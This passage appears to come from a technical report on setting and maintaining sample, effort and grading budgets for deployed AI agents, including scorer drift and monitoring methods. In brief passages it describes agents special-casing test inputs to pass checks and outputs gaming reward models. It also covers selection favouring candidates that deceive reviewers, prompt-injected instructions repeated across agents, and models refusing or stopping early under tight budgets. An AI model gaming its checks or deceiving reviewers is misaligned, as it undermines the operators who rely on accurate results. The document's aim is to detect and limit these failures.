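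Some parts of the table have better support than others. The smaller budgets for costly errors follow from the HumanEval experiment and from arithmetic that holds for any workload mixing easy and hard tasks. The advice to add a different kind of check depends on the checks making independent mistakes, which the operator has to measure. The approval column is close to the defaults of Waghmare and Sufi, who say their experiments do not show that the system reduces real-world harm. The table has four tiers only for convenience.

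The budget should depend on the action rather than the agent, because one task may need several tiers. For example, a coding agent could compare 16 patches on a branch, test the two best database changes on a copy of the database, and prepare a single email to customers for a person to send. An unfamiliar tool should stay in the strictest tier until someone has examined it.

Human approval takes people's time, so the table lists it for only a few actions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs in which nothing was wrong and found that their policy would have asked for permission 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without a permission request. People also stop approving actions individually. According to Anthropic, new users of its coding agent let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in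 more than 40%, although the experienced users also interrupted it more often.

Drawing many candidates may also make human approval less reliable. A scorer that shares the reviewer's blind spots will tend to pick the candidate whose flaws the reviewer is least likely to notice, so the winner out of 64 candidates may be more deceptive than a single draft. No experiment described here measures this effect, but it is a reason to keep the sample budget small in the strictest tier, even when a person makes the final decision.

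Limits on single decisions don't limit the total. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes giving a military agent a budget for cumulative irreversible consequences, which commanders would set for each mission. Once the agent had used up the budget, it would have to stop for human re-authorisation. An operator with many agents needs a budget that they all share, because agents tend to make the same mistakes. Among benchmark runs in *The Irreversibility Budget* that met the same planted instruction, an average of 84% produced the same external effect. If 50 agents may each take one irreversible action without approval, a single malicious message could lead to the same harmful action about 42 times.

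## Which limits do operators get, and do they change the defaults?

Operators need a setting to enforce a budget. Most of the settings that Anthropic and OpenAI offer control how much work a model does on one attempt, and only a few control how many attempts a scorer evaluates.

### Effort levels and token limits

The most prominent setting is effort. Anthropic's *Effort*, as it stood in November 2026, describes five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Most Claude models default to high when an API request names no level, but Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 default to medium. The level affects everything the model writes, including reasoning, answers and tool calls. Anthropic calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". A model at low effort still reasons about a hard problem, but less than it would at high. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic says that high already provides most of the gain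 in capability, and that max costs more than xhigh, often for only a small improvement.

OpenAI's reasoning models have a similar setting, with levels from none to max. OpenAI sets the default separately for each model, and several current ones, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, default to medium. Defaults can change sharply between versions. According to Microsoft's reference page *ReasoningEffort type*, every model before GPT-5.1 defaulted to medium, but GPT-5.1 defaulted to no reasoning. A program that had never set a level would have lost reasoning when it switched to GPT-5.1.

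Both companies also let the operator set a hard limit on the tokens in a single response, called max_tokens at Anthropic and max_output_tokens at OpenAI. The limit can be as high as 128,000 on Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the same maximum for that model. A response stops when it reaches the limit, even if it is unfinished. Reasoning counts towards the limit, so if the limit is low, the operator may be charged for a response with no visible answer. OpenAI therefore recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. The limit applies to each request separately, so an agent that makes 30 requests with a limit of 64,000 tokens can still generate about 1.9 million tokens.

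Anthropic's task budgets let the operator set a number of tokens for a whole task. The model receives a running countdown that it can use to pace itself. Anthropic's *Task budgets* gives the example of an agent that checks code for security problems with a budget of 100,000 tokens. Over three requests, the agent generates 15,000 tokens and reads 4,000 tokens of tool results, which leaves 81,000. The program resends the earlier conversation with every request, but the countdown includes those tokens only once.

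A task budget is advisory, so the model may exceed it to finish an action. The smallest budget Anthropic accepts is 20,000 tokens. Anthropic suggests running a representative sample of tasks without a budget, recording how many tokens each uses, and starting from the 99th percentile. A budget at this level curbs runaway tasks and rarely affects others. With a sample of 200 tasks, the 99th percentile depends on the two or three tasks that use the most tokens.

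A budget that is too small changes what the agent does long before the tokens run out. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Task budgets* warned of "refusal-like behavior". A model given 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding may decline the task, do only a small part of it or stop early. An operator who sees unexplained refusals after setting a budget should raise it before looking for other causes.

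In November 2026, task budgets were in beta on most recent Claude models, including Fable 5 and later, Opus 4.7 and later, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.6 did not support them. Neither did Anthropic's agent products: Claude Code, Cowork (an agent for office work) and Managed Agents (a service that runs agents on Anthropic's servers).

### Loops and parallel agents

Managed Agents has a setting that limits selection. As Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes, the operator writes a checklist for the finished work, and a separate grader checks the agent's work against it. The grader identifies any criteria the work doesn't meet, and the agent revises and resubmits it. The default limit is three rounds, which the operator can raise to as many as 20.

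This is close to stopping at the first acceptance, so it has the same problem with late acceptances. Suppose the agent can't do a task at all and the grader wrongly accepts 10% of bad drafts. If the grader's errors are independent, a bad draft gets through 27% of the time with three rounds and 88% of the time with 20. Repeated verdicts would lower these figures, but the feedback could raise them, because the agent learns from it which criteria its work still has to appear to meet. The n × p rule for rare harms doesn't cover this loop either, because the agent writes later drafts in response to the grader, so they aren't fresh draws from the reference policy.

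In Claude Code, a user can set a goal instead. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that a small, fast model checks after every turn whether the goal has been met, and Claude starts another turn if it hasn't. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* recommends giving an explicit limit, such as "stop after 5 tries", and a condition that a program can verify, such as the number of tests passed. Tests make the check more reliable, though an agent can still pass them by writing code that treats the test inputs as special cases. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature, and OpenAI advises users to name one objective and one stopping condition.

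Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes how Claude Code can also run dozens or hundreds of agents for one job, using scripts that Claude writes. By default, up to 16 agents work at the same time, and the user can change this limit to any number from 1 to 256. One run can start up to 1,000 agents in total. Claude also has a size guideline, by default fewer than 10 agents, or fewer than 5 on the cheaper Pro plan, which it can exceed if the task needs more. Above 25 agents or a projected 1.5 million tokens, the user gets a warning, but the run continues.

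None of these figures is strictly a sample budget. The limit of 16 affects how fast a run finishes, not how many candidates it produces. If each agent checks a different file, no selection takes place. If several agents draft competing plans and another agent picks the best, the number of drafts is the sample budget, and it can be as large as the script makes it.

An organisation can cap its users' effort level in Claude Code, but this does not limit the number of agents. The cap leaves on the ultracode setting, which has Claude plan a workflow for every substantial task and turns off the warning about large runs. To rule out ultracode, an administrator has to turn off workflows altogether.

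OpenAI's closest equivalent in the API is pro mode, which does more work on each answer and charges for the extra tokens. Operators choose between standard and pro, so they can't use this setting to request four attempts instead of 16.

### What each control limits

| Control | What it limits | Default | Range | Enforced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort (both companies) | Tokens, loosely | Mostly high at Anthropic, often medium at OpenAI | Up to max | No |
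| Task budget (Anthropic) | Tokens in one turn of an agent's work | None | 20,000 or more | No |
| Output limit (both companies) | Tokens in one response | The operator's choice | Up to 128,000 on GPT-6 Astra and Sonnet 5.5 | Yes |
| Outcome rounds (Managed Agents) | Grading rounds | 3 | Up to 20 | Yes |
| Goal limit (Claude Code) | Grading rounds | The user's choice | The user's choice | Yes |
| Workflow size guideline (Claude Code) | Agents in one run | Fewer than 10 | From fewer than 5 to unrestricted | No |
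| Workflow total (Claude Code) | Agents in one run | 1,000 | Fixed | Yes |
| Concurrent agents (Claude Code) | Agents working at once | 16 | 1 to 256 | Yes |

No control in the table limits divergence. An operator can cap the likelihood ratio only indirectly, by limiting how many independent candidates a scorer compares. The most dependable way is to write a loop that requests n answers from the API, scores them and returns one. The operator then sets the sample budget in their own code, and there is no provider default for it.

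More effort, such as a higher cap on turns, changes the attempt itself without giving the scorer more attempts to choose from. It is easy to confuse with selection because both use more compute to get better results. In the earlier pass/fail example, extra candidates could not lift the success rate above 79%. If more effort raised the model's accuracy per attempt from 30% to 40% and the checker's error rates stayed the same, that ceiling would rise to 86%. More reasoning can therefore reduce the harm from a faulty scorer, but with enough samples the scorer's errors eventually have their full effect.

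The separation is less clear for agents that test their own work. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, an agent at higher effort reads more files, runs more tests and double-checks more often. An agent that keeps revising its code until the visible tests pass is optimising against those tests within a single attempt. Operators can measure this effect by comparing visible and hidden test results at each effort level.

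### When Anthropic lowered a default

The best-documented test of whether people change a default comes from Claude Code. In February 2026, Claude Code ran the new Opus 4.6 at high effort unless the user chose otherwise. Some users complained that it occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and that it used too many tokens. In Anthropic's internal tests, the model was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks at medium effort. Medium effort also avoided the very long waits and made users' allowances last longer. On 4 March, the company made medium the default and explained why in a dialog box, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April.

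Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had written on 6 March that anyone could switch levels and that the choice would carry over to later sessions. Anthropic then added startup notices and an effort selector, and brought back a keyword that requests deeper reasoning, but most users kept medium. On 7 April Anthropic reversed the change, which it later called "the wrong tradeoff", after users said they would rather start with more intelligence and turn it down for simple tasks.

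Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported on 14 April that people who paid for the Pro versions of Cowork or Claude's desktop app could not change the effort level. Nolan also wrote that Anthropic still planned to test high effort for Teams and Enterprise customers, although Anthropic dates the reversal to a week earlier. Anthropic has since added an effort selector to Claude's chat app and marks the recommended level for each model as "Default".

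The complaints are weak evidence of how much harm the lower default did, because other things went wrong at about the same time. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. From 16 to 20 April, an instruction to write less made its code worse. The most widely shared complaint was apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip maker AMD. She found that Claude had begun to read less before editing, but she dated the shift to a period that began in late February, before the default changed. Cherny replied that she had probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic had stopped displaying the model's full reasoning. A research manager at Microsoft found the work "extremely sloppy" even with effort set to max, so the lower default can't explain that complaint.

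Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power. The company denied this and attributed the change to feedback about delays and token use. None of the three changes affected the API, so operators who used the model directly kept their previous settings.

Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changed Claude Code's standing instructions. Any change that might make the model less intelligent would go through a trial period, more tests and a gradual release. More of Anthropic's staff would also use exactly the same version as the public.

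This is evidence about effort defaults, not about how people treat sample counts. It is also only the company's observation, with no percentage for "most users" and no comparison with people who saw no notices. Some users may have read the notices and preferred medium, while others may have ignored them. An operator's sample count is probably even easier to neglect. People notice when an agent is slow or careless, but someone who receives only the winning candidate can't see how many others the scorer rejected.

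Medium has since become the default again for three newer models in Claude Code: Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic's *Model configuration* explains the choice for Opus 5.5, which at medium matched or beat the older Opus 5 at high in tests of coding and office work. This is a stronger justification than the one in March because users who accept the new default do not lose quality on those tests compared with the old model.

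### Who should choose?

Providers can test their models on far more tasks than most operators can. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks and a new setting lowers this to 67%. An operator who tested each setting on a separate sample of tasks would need about 1,900 tasks per setting for the drop to equal two standard errors. A pilot of 200 tasks would usually miss it. A good default therefore helps most the people who will never run tests, and the Claude Code case suggests there are many of them.

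But provider testing can miss problems too. The instruction to write less passed several weeks of internal tests before Anthropic released it, and only a broader set of evaluations later revealed a 3% drop on one of them. Providers also choose defaults for an average user. A default with "slightly lower intelligence" on most tasks could do much worse on the hardest ones, which matter most to someone who uses the agent mainly for complex engineering.

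Operators know how bad an error would be, and this can matter more for setting the number of attempts than anything the provider knows. In the earlier example with easy and hard tasks, raising the penalty for wrong answers was enough to lower the best limit from three attempts to one. Even a provider that had tested its model perfectly couldn't choose between those limits without knowing how bad an error would be.

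Operators and providers also have different interests. A provider that charges a flat subscription saves money when each request uses fewer tokens, while one that charges by the token earns more when requests use more. An operator therefore has reason to ask what the provider was trying to improve when it chose a default, though neither incentive shows that the default is wrong.

On balance, it makes sense for operators to start from the provider's default effort level, because the best level depends heavily on the model, and then adjust it after a pilot. Anthropic repeatedly advises operators to run an "effort sweep" on their own tests. Operators should set the number of attempts and grading rounds themselves where errors would have serious consequences.

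People can also mistake a default for a safety setting. The published reasons for Anthropic's effort defaults concern capability, speed and token use, not the rate of rare harms. For outcomes, the default of three rounds comes with no figure for how often the grader accepts bad work, and that rate will depend on the operator's checklist anyway.

Higher effort isn't always safer. At low effort, Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check in long agent tasks. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 tested more edge cases at higher effort but also made more choices on their own. An agent at lower effort is more likely to ask for missing information. An operator might want the agent both to check thoroughly and to ask a person before making an irreversible payment, but no effort level guarantees both. Requiring approval for every payment is more reliable than any effort level.

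### A number, a name or a stated risk

The provider can let operators express a limit as a number, a named level or a risk they are willing to accept.

A limit such as "at most four attempts" means the same thing whichever model runs, and anyone can check whether the system stayed within it. For independent candidates, it also caps the likelihood ratio at 4. But the operator has to know that four is a sensible choice, and the limit's effect on quality depends on the model and the scorer.

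A named level suits people who want a reasonable balance without thinking about tokens, and the provider can adjust what it means for each new model. But the same level can mean different amounts of work. Anthropic calibrates the levels separately for each model, and Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level. The default can also differ between products that use the same model. Sonnet 5.5 defaults to high through the API and to medium in Claude Code.

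A stated risk, such as "at most 1% of submitted patches may be wrong", is closest to what operators care about. But converting the 1% into a number of attempts requires labelled results from the operator's own tasks and checker, which the provider doesn't have. The product could let the operator upload labelled results from a pilot, then calculate the limit and show it. Without such data, it should display a warning that it can't support the stated risk.

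Organisations need a maximum as well as a default. In Claude Code, an administrator can set a default effort level that users can change, or a maximum that they can't exceed. The maximum matters more for attempts and grading rounds, because one user who raises the count from 3 to 20 can undo the choice the organisation made for everyone.

Until better settings exist, an operator can at least state every level and count and record them with each run. Anthropic gives the same advice for effort. A program that doesn't set an effort level will drop from high to medium when it moves from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. Recording the level lets the operator tell whether a change in the results came from the new model or the new setting.

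## Does a budget still hold after the tasks, model or scorer change?

Every procedure described so far measures one combination of tasks, model and scorer, and a deployed agent rarely keeps all three for long. New tasks mainly change how often the model succeeds. A new model changes that too, and it makes different mistakes, which the scorer may catch more or less often. A new scorer doesn't change the candidates, but it can change which one is selected.

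### When the tasks get harder

In the earlier example, 80% of tasks were easy and 20% were hard. A wrong submission did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, and the best limit was 2 attempts. Suppose hard tasks grow to half the workload while the model and the checker stay the same.

| Limit on attempts | Score per 100 tasks, 20% hard | Score per 100 tasks, 50% hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0 | **19.5** |
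| 2 | **55.7** | 11.9 |
| 3 | 52.8 | 1.0 |

The best limit drops from 2 attempts to 1, and keeping the old limit loses 7.6 points. A second attempt stops being worthwhile once hard tasks exceed 31% of the workload, and above 69% even the first attempt does more harm than good.

A drop in how often the checker accepts the first attempt is a warning sign that can be measured without labels. The checker accepts the first attempt on 48% of tasks in the new workload, down from 69% in the old one.

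Harder tasks can also make a checker worse at recognising correct work. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve problems from 12 benchmarks and check one another's solutions. The checkers accepted correct solutions less often on harder problems, but their ability to catch wrong ones showed no clear trend with difficulty. The example keeps the checker's error rates fixed, so it probably understates the harm from harder tasks.

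If the operator can recognise the kinds of task in advance, for example by programming language, the old labels may be enough to find the new limit. Counting each hard task in the old pilot 2.5 times (50% ÷ 20%) and each easy one 0.625 times (50% ÷ 80%) reproduces the scores for the new workload. Weighted conformal methods use the same correction to keep their guarantees when inputs shift. Weighting adds noise, so the 200 weighted tasks carry about as much information as 128 unweighted ones. It also can't correct for a kind of task that the pilot never included.

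### A better model can need a smaller budget

Iyengar confirmed Stroebl and colleagues' earlier finding that wrong programs from stronger models pass fixed tests more often. On HumanEval, the share of wrong solutions that passed the basic tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, one of the weakest of 17 models, to 31% for GPT-4o. This share rose almost in step with the models' accuracy. Ten models showed the same pattern on MBPP. Zhou and colleagues also found it when language models did the checking.

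These percentages are shares of wrong answers, and a stronger model gives fewer wrong answers. If a model is wrong on 90% of attempts and 1.5% of its wrong answers pass the tests, 1.4% of its attempts end in an accepted wrong answer. If a model is wrong on 10% of attempts and 31% of its wrong answers pass, 3.1% of its attempts do.

A model that solves more tasks can still leave the operator worse off if more of its wrong answers pass the checker. In the original workload with 20% hard tasks, suppose a new model raises the solve rate per attempt from 80% to 90% on easy tasks and from 5% to 10% on hard ones, but the share of its wrong answers that pass the checker rises from 10% to 30%. With 2 attempts, correct submissions rise from 77.4 to 80.3 per 100 tasks, but wrong ones rise from 5.4 to 11.4, and the score falls from 55.7 to 34.8. The best limit is now 1 attempt, which scores 42.8. That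 is still below the old model's score, so the operator should improve the checker before switching models.

Scorers that give a number are easier to fix because, unlike pass/fail tests, they have an acceptance threshold that can be reset for a new model. Iyengar compared wrong mathematics answers from two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, using 19 reward models. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with 16 of the 19. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, that number fell to 9, about what chance would give. The reward models had been scoring the larger model's answers higher whether they were right or wrong. Resetting the threshold requires labelled answers from the new model.

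Those labels should cover the new model's own mistakes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) notes that a checker can be excellent at catching random or artificial errors and still miss the ones a particular model tends to make.

A new prompt can have as large an effect as a new model. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested a system that answered only when the model's confidence passed a threshold meant to keep the risk of error within 10%. Under a prompt that asked for reasoning, the risk was 20.3% with the old threshold and 6.7% with a recalibrated one. The threshold needed no change for a more formal prompt.

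Effort settings don't carry over between models either. The levels are calibrated separately for each model, so Anthropic advises running a new effort sweep after every model switch.

A model can also adapt to a scorer that stays the same. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on checkers used in training, describes a model trained to earn high ratings from a scorer that grades each reasoning step. When researchers rephrased the model's responses, 43% of the gain in ratings disappeared, so a large part of the gain came from wording. An agent that keeps notes on which submissions passed could drift in the same direction without retraining.

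Training a model on its own selected outputs also uses up part of the divergence budget. If an operator trains a model to imitate best-of-16 perfectly and then runs best-of-16 on the result, an exploit can become up to 256 times as likely as in the original model. The new system's settings would show only the second factor of 16.

### What a judge update does to a budget

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models judge the same 220 to 300 research proposals.

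| Judge update | Average score | Share of the top-rated 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | More lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | No clear change | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 93% of proposals got the same score | 59% |

Running the same version twice also changes part of the selection. The updates added 12, 35 and 14 percentage points to that.

If every score moves by the same amount, best-of-n picks the same winners, but a fixed acceptance threshold lets through more or fewer candidates. When the judge changed from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, scores on the proposals fell by 0.73 standard deviations, and the two versions gave different pass/fail results for a third of the proposals. Rescaling the scores using 48 proposals that both versions had rated cut that share to 19%.

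Thresholds can also fail when scores shift more for some tasks than for others. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) lowered the scores for each prompt by the average score of other responses to that prompt. This never changes which response to a prompt ranks highest, so it doesn't affect best-of-n. But when six reward models were used to select the top 30% of responses across all prompts, the adjustment replaced 23% to 50% of the selection and made it less helpful on average.

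If a scorer update changes the order of the candidates, best-of-n selects different winners and the operator has to repeat the sweep. Gemma 4 scored weak proposals lower than Gemma 3 did, but scored strong ones higher. A linear rescaling of the old scores explained less than 8% of the variation in the gap between the versions.

After an update, the Mistral judge's scores barely distinguished between proposals. With such a scorer, best-of-16 uses 16 times the compute of a single attempt and does little better than a random pick. The judge's comments didn't reveal the problem because they were still specific to each proposal, and its separate lists of defects still distinguished flawed proposals from sound ones. The same update didn't cause this problem when the judge reviewed code, so operators have to test a new judge on their own kind of task.

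Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls before any switch, with both versions rating the same few dozen items:

- If more than half of the new scores are identical, or the new judge barely separates good items from flawed ones, don't use it.
- If the two versions' rankings differ more than two runs of the same version would, rescore everything or keep the old judge.
- If the rankings agree but more than 10% of items cross the acceptance threshold, recalibrate the scores.

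They chose these limits after seeing much of their data, but the rule gave a sensible diagnosis for two later changes, including the move to GPT-5.5.

Newer judges are not reliably stricter or better. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in judges that grade essays. Agreement with the existing grades rose with one update of Anthropic's Sonnet model and fell by more with the next. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successively larger Qwen3 judges and successive MiniMax releases. The only robust improvement was between the Qwen3 judges with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

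Scorers can also fail without an update, because their inputs change. *Checking the Checkers* tested scorers on "answers" that were only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. A change in format can make a budget wrong for one scorer but not for another. In the experiment by Gui and colleagues, answer-only input lowered one reward model's best n from 64 to 4, while a second reward model still improved up to n = 256.

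Fine-tuned judges have this problem whenever the models they grade improve. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that continual training on newer responses balanced performance on old and new responses better than training on only stronger or only weaker responses.

### What each procedure takes for granted

| Procedure | What has to stay the same | How it fails | Is the failure visible? |
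|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep over n | The tasks, the model and the order in which the scorer ranks candidates | The peak moves away from the chosen n | No, the winners' proxy scores can still look good |
| Labelled pilot | The model's success rates and the checker's error rates | The plan uses the wrong number of attempts or the wrong strictness | Partly, through acceptance rates |
| Fitted KL curve | Everything a sweep needs, and the curve's shape beyond the data | The calculated peak is wrong | Only if the operator samples near that peak |
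| Risk cap (n × p) | The harm's probability in an ordinary run | The harm becomes likelier, and the true limit rises with it | Rarely, because the harm is too rare to count |
| Cost rule | The accuracy of late acceptances and the damage an error does | Later attempts lose more than they gain | Only with labels grouped by attempt |
| Provider default | What the provider means by the setting | Cost, speed or quality changes | Cost and speed show it quickly, quality may not |

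An operator who relies on a pilot can mistake a higher acceptance rate for an improvement. Suppose an update makes the checker in the original workload accept 20% of wrong answers instead of 10%. First-attempt acceptances rise from 69% to 72%, but the score with 2 attempts falls from 55.7 to 34.4, and the best limit drops to 1.

The risk cap still holds after a change of scorer, but a new model affects it more than any other procedure, because the clean runs came from the old model. An operator who needed 30,000 clean runs to justify a single draw has to collect them again.

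Conformal Policy Control corrects for changes in the agent's own behaviour, but Prinster and colleagues assume in a footnote that the environment stays the same. If a supplier changes its refund rules, a previously harmless action may become harmful, and the old calibration records won't show it. An operator who keeps recording losses will eventually notice the change.

Jang and colleagues are unusually explicit about what would invalidate their certificates for plant controllers. Their list includes selecting particular controllers before certification, a training process that changes over time and a certifier that keeps updating. An operator could attach a similar list to any budget.

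### Telling a real decline from noise

Small declines take many labelled tasks to detect. With the earlier figure of 1,900 tasks per group, an operator has only about an even chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 67%. An 80% chance at the 5% significance level requires about 3,750 labelled tasks from before the change and as many from after it. At five minutes per label, that is more than 600 hours of expert work. Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% with the same 80% chance takes only about 360 tasks per group.

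If the operator is making the change, for example by switching models, testing both versions on the same tasks requires fewer tasks than testing each on a different set. If the new version fails on 6.5% of tasks that the old one solved, and solves 3.5% that the old one failed, about 870 tasks are enough to detect the net drop of 3 percentage points. This method doesn't work when the tasks themselves change, because the old and new results then come from different tasks.

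Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. An operator who runs a separate test at the 5% level every week has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 weeks. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) examined a common version of this practice, a rolling test repeated after every observation, using simulated streams in which nothing changed. The test raised an alarm in 75% of the streams.

Conformal test martingales solve this by treating the evidence as winnings from a fair bet. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, explain the method, which in simplified form works as follows:

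1. Give each new task a strangeness score, such as the gap between its predicted and actual result. Let p be the share of earlier tasks that were at least as strange. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
2. Start with a stake of 1 and bet that p will be low. Each bet multiplies the stake by 1.5 − p, which averages 1 if nothing has changed.
3. Raise an alarm when the stake reaches 20.

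If nothing changes, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the operator watches. If every new task is stranger than 90% of the old ones, each bet multiplies the stake by 1.4, so the stake passes 20 and triggers the alarm after nine tasks. The full method also bets on high values of p.

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) object that even a harmless change can set off such an alarm. They instead track the error rate, calculating an upper limit on the original rate and a lower limit on the current one, which they update as labels arrive. Their method raises an alarm only when the current lower limit exceeds the original upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance. The limits hold at all times simultaneously, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level the operator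 sets.

Their basic test averages over the whole period since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a recent decline. If success falls to 60% after 2,000 tasks at 70%, the average drops by only 3.3 points over the next 1,000 tasks. Starting new tests at regular intervals avoids this.

*WATCH* reduces harmless alarms differently, by reweighting earlier tasks to allow for mild changes in the inputs. It raises an alarm only when the reweighting can't account for the results. A second monitor tracks the inputs alone. If the main alarm goes off while the inputs look normal, the same kind of request is now producing different results, as might happen after an unannounced update to a tool.

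When a language model judge supplies the labels, the score could fall because the agent got worse or because the judge got stricter. To tell these apart, Li uses anchors, which are fixed items that people have already labelled. The current judge rescores the anchors repeatedly, and a betting test like the one above tracks the gap between its scores and the human labels. Changes in the agent can't affect this gap, so an alarm is evidence that the judge has changed.

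Li tested the method on a real change of judge, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most scores slightly. When the method used 200 anchors and rescored one for every five items, it detected the change in all 60 runs on assistant responses, typically after about 500 items, and in 50 of 60 runs on summaries. When it used 50 anchors and rescored one for every 20 items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

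Averages can also hide a problem confined to one kind of task. When Li made the agent worse on a single topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline, while separate monitors for each topic did. Separate monitors need more labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use fewer true labels by combining them with many synthetic ones. The true labels correct for errors in the synthetic ones, but the method only slightly reduces the number of true labels needed if the synthetic labels miss the same flaws as the scorer.

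### A maintenance routine

The evidence supports the parts of the following routine, but not yet the combination.

1. Log every candidate in the order the system drew it, with its score and the versions of the model, prompt, tools and scorer.
2. Label a random sample of submitted results every month with the better check.
3. For a small random share of tasks, submit a single candidate without selection.
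4. Keep one fixed set of labelled candidates for detecting changes in the scorer, and a second set that includes the current model's latest mistakes.
5. Recalibrate after any change to the model, prompt, tools, effort level or scorer, when a new kind of task arrives, when the cost of an error changes, when first-attempt acceptances move noticeably in either direction, or when a monitor raises an alarm.
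6. Use a lower budget until the new calibration is complete.

With 16 candidates per task in the log, the operator can work out what a smaller budget would have done. Best-of-8 would have returned the top-rated of the first eight candidates. Half of the time, this is the same candidate that best-of-16 submitted, so comparing the two budgets needs an extra label on only half of the tasks. For an agent that selects at every step, the log contains the rejected actions but not what would have happened after them.

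Like any pool, the log cannot be used to estimate the effect of an n larger than the number of candidates drawn. To measure that effect, the operator has to draw larger pools for some tasks without submitting the results. This matters most after the system falls back to a lower budget, because drawing only one candidate produces no evidence for raising the limit again.

If an agent's success rate is well established at 70%, a monthly sample of 200 labels has an 80% chance of revealing a fall of about 9 points and is more likely to miss smaller ones. The operator should therefore recalibrate after every known change instead of waiting for an alarm. Specifying an exact version of a hosted model, where the provider allows it, also helps by preventing unannounced changes to the model.

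Comparing tasks with and without selection helps to locate a problem. If results get worse in both groups, the tasks or the model have probably changed. If they get worse only with selection, either the scorer has changed or it fails to detect the model's new mistakes. In the opening example, where choosing among 16 patches gained 18 points, leaving 5% of tasks without selection would lower the overall success rate by 0.9 points. About 100 labelled tasks in each group would show whether a gain of that size still existed. The operator could also label a random candidate from each logged pool without lowering the success rate, but only submitted work leads to outcomes such as complaints and reverted patches.

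The right fallback depends on what changed. After a scorer update, it is usually best to return to the old scorer and its old budget, if that scorer is still available. If the new scorer gives nearly everything the same score, n should be 1. After a model update, the operator can start with a budget well below the old peak and raise it as labels arrive. A smaller n doesn't help if the new model causes harm more often in a single draw, so if that risk is serious, the operator should keep the old model until the new one has its own record.

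Recalibration can also make things worse, as it did for one of the three simulator errors in the robot study. Before replacing an old setting, the operator should test the new one on tasks that weren't used to choose it.
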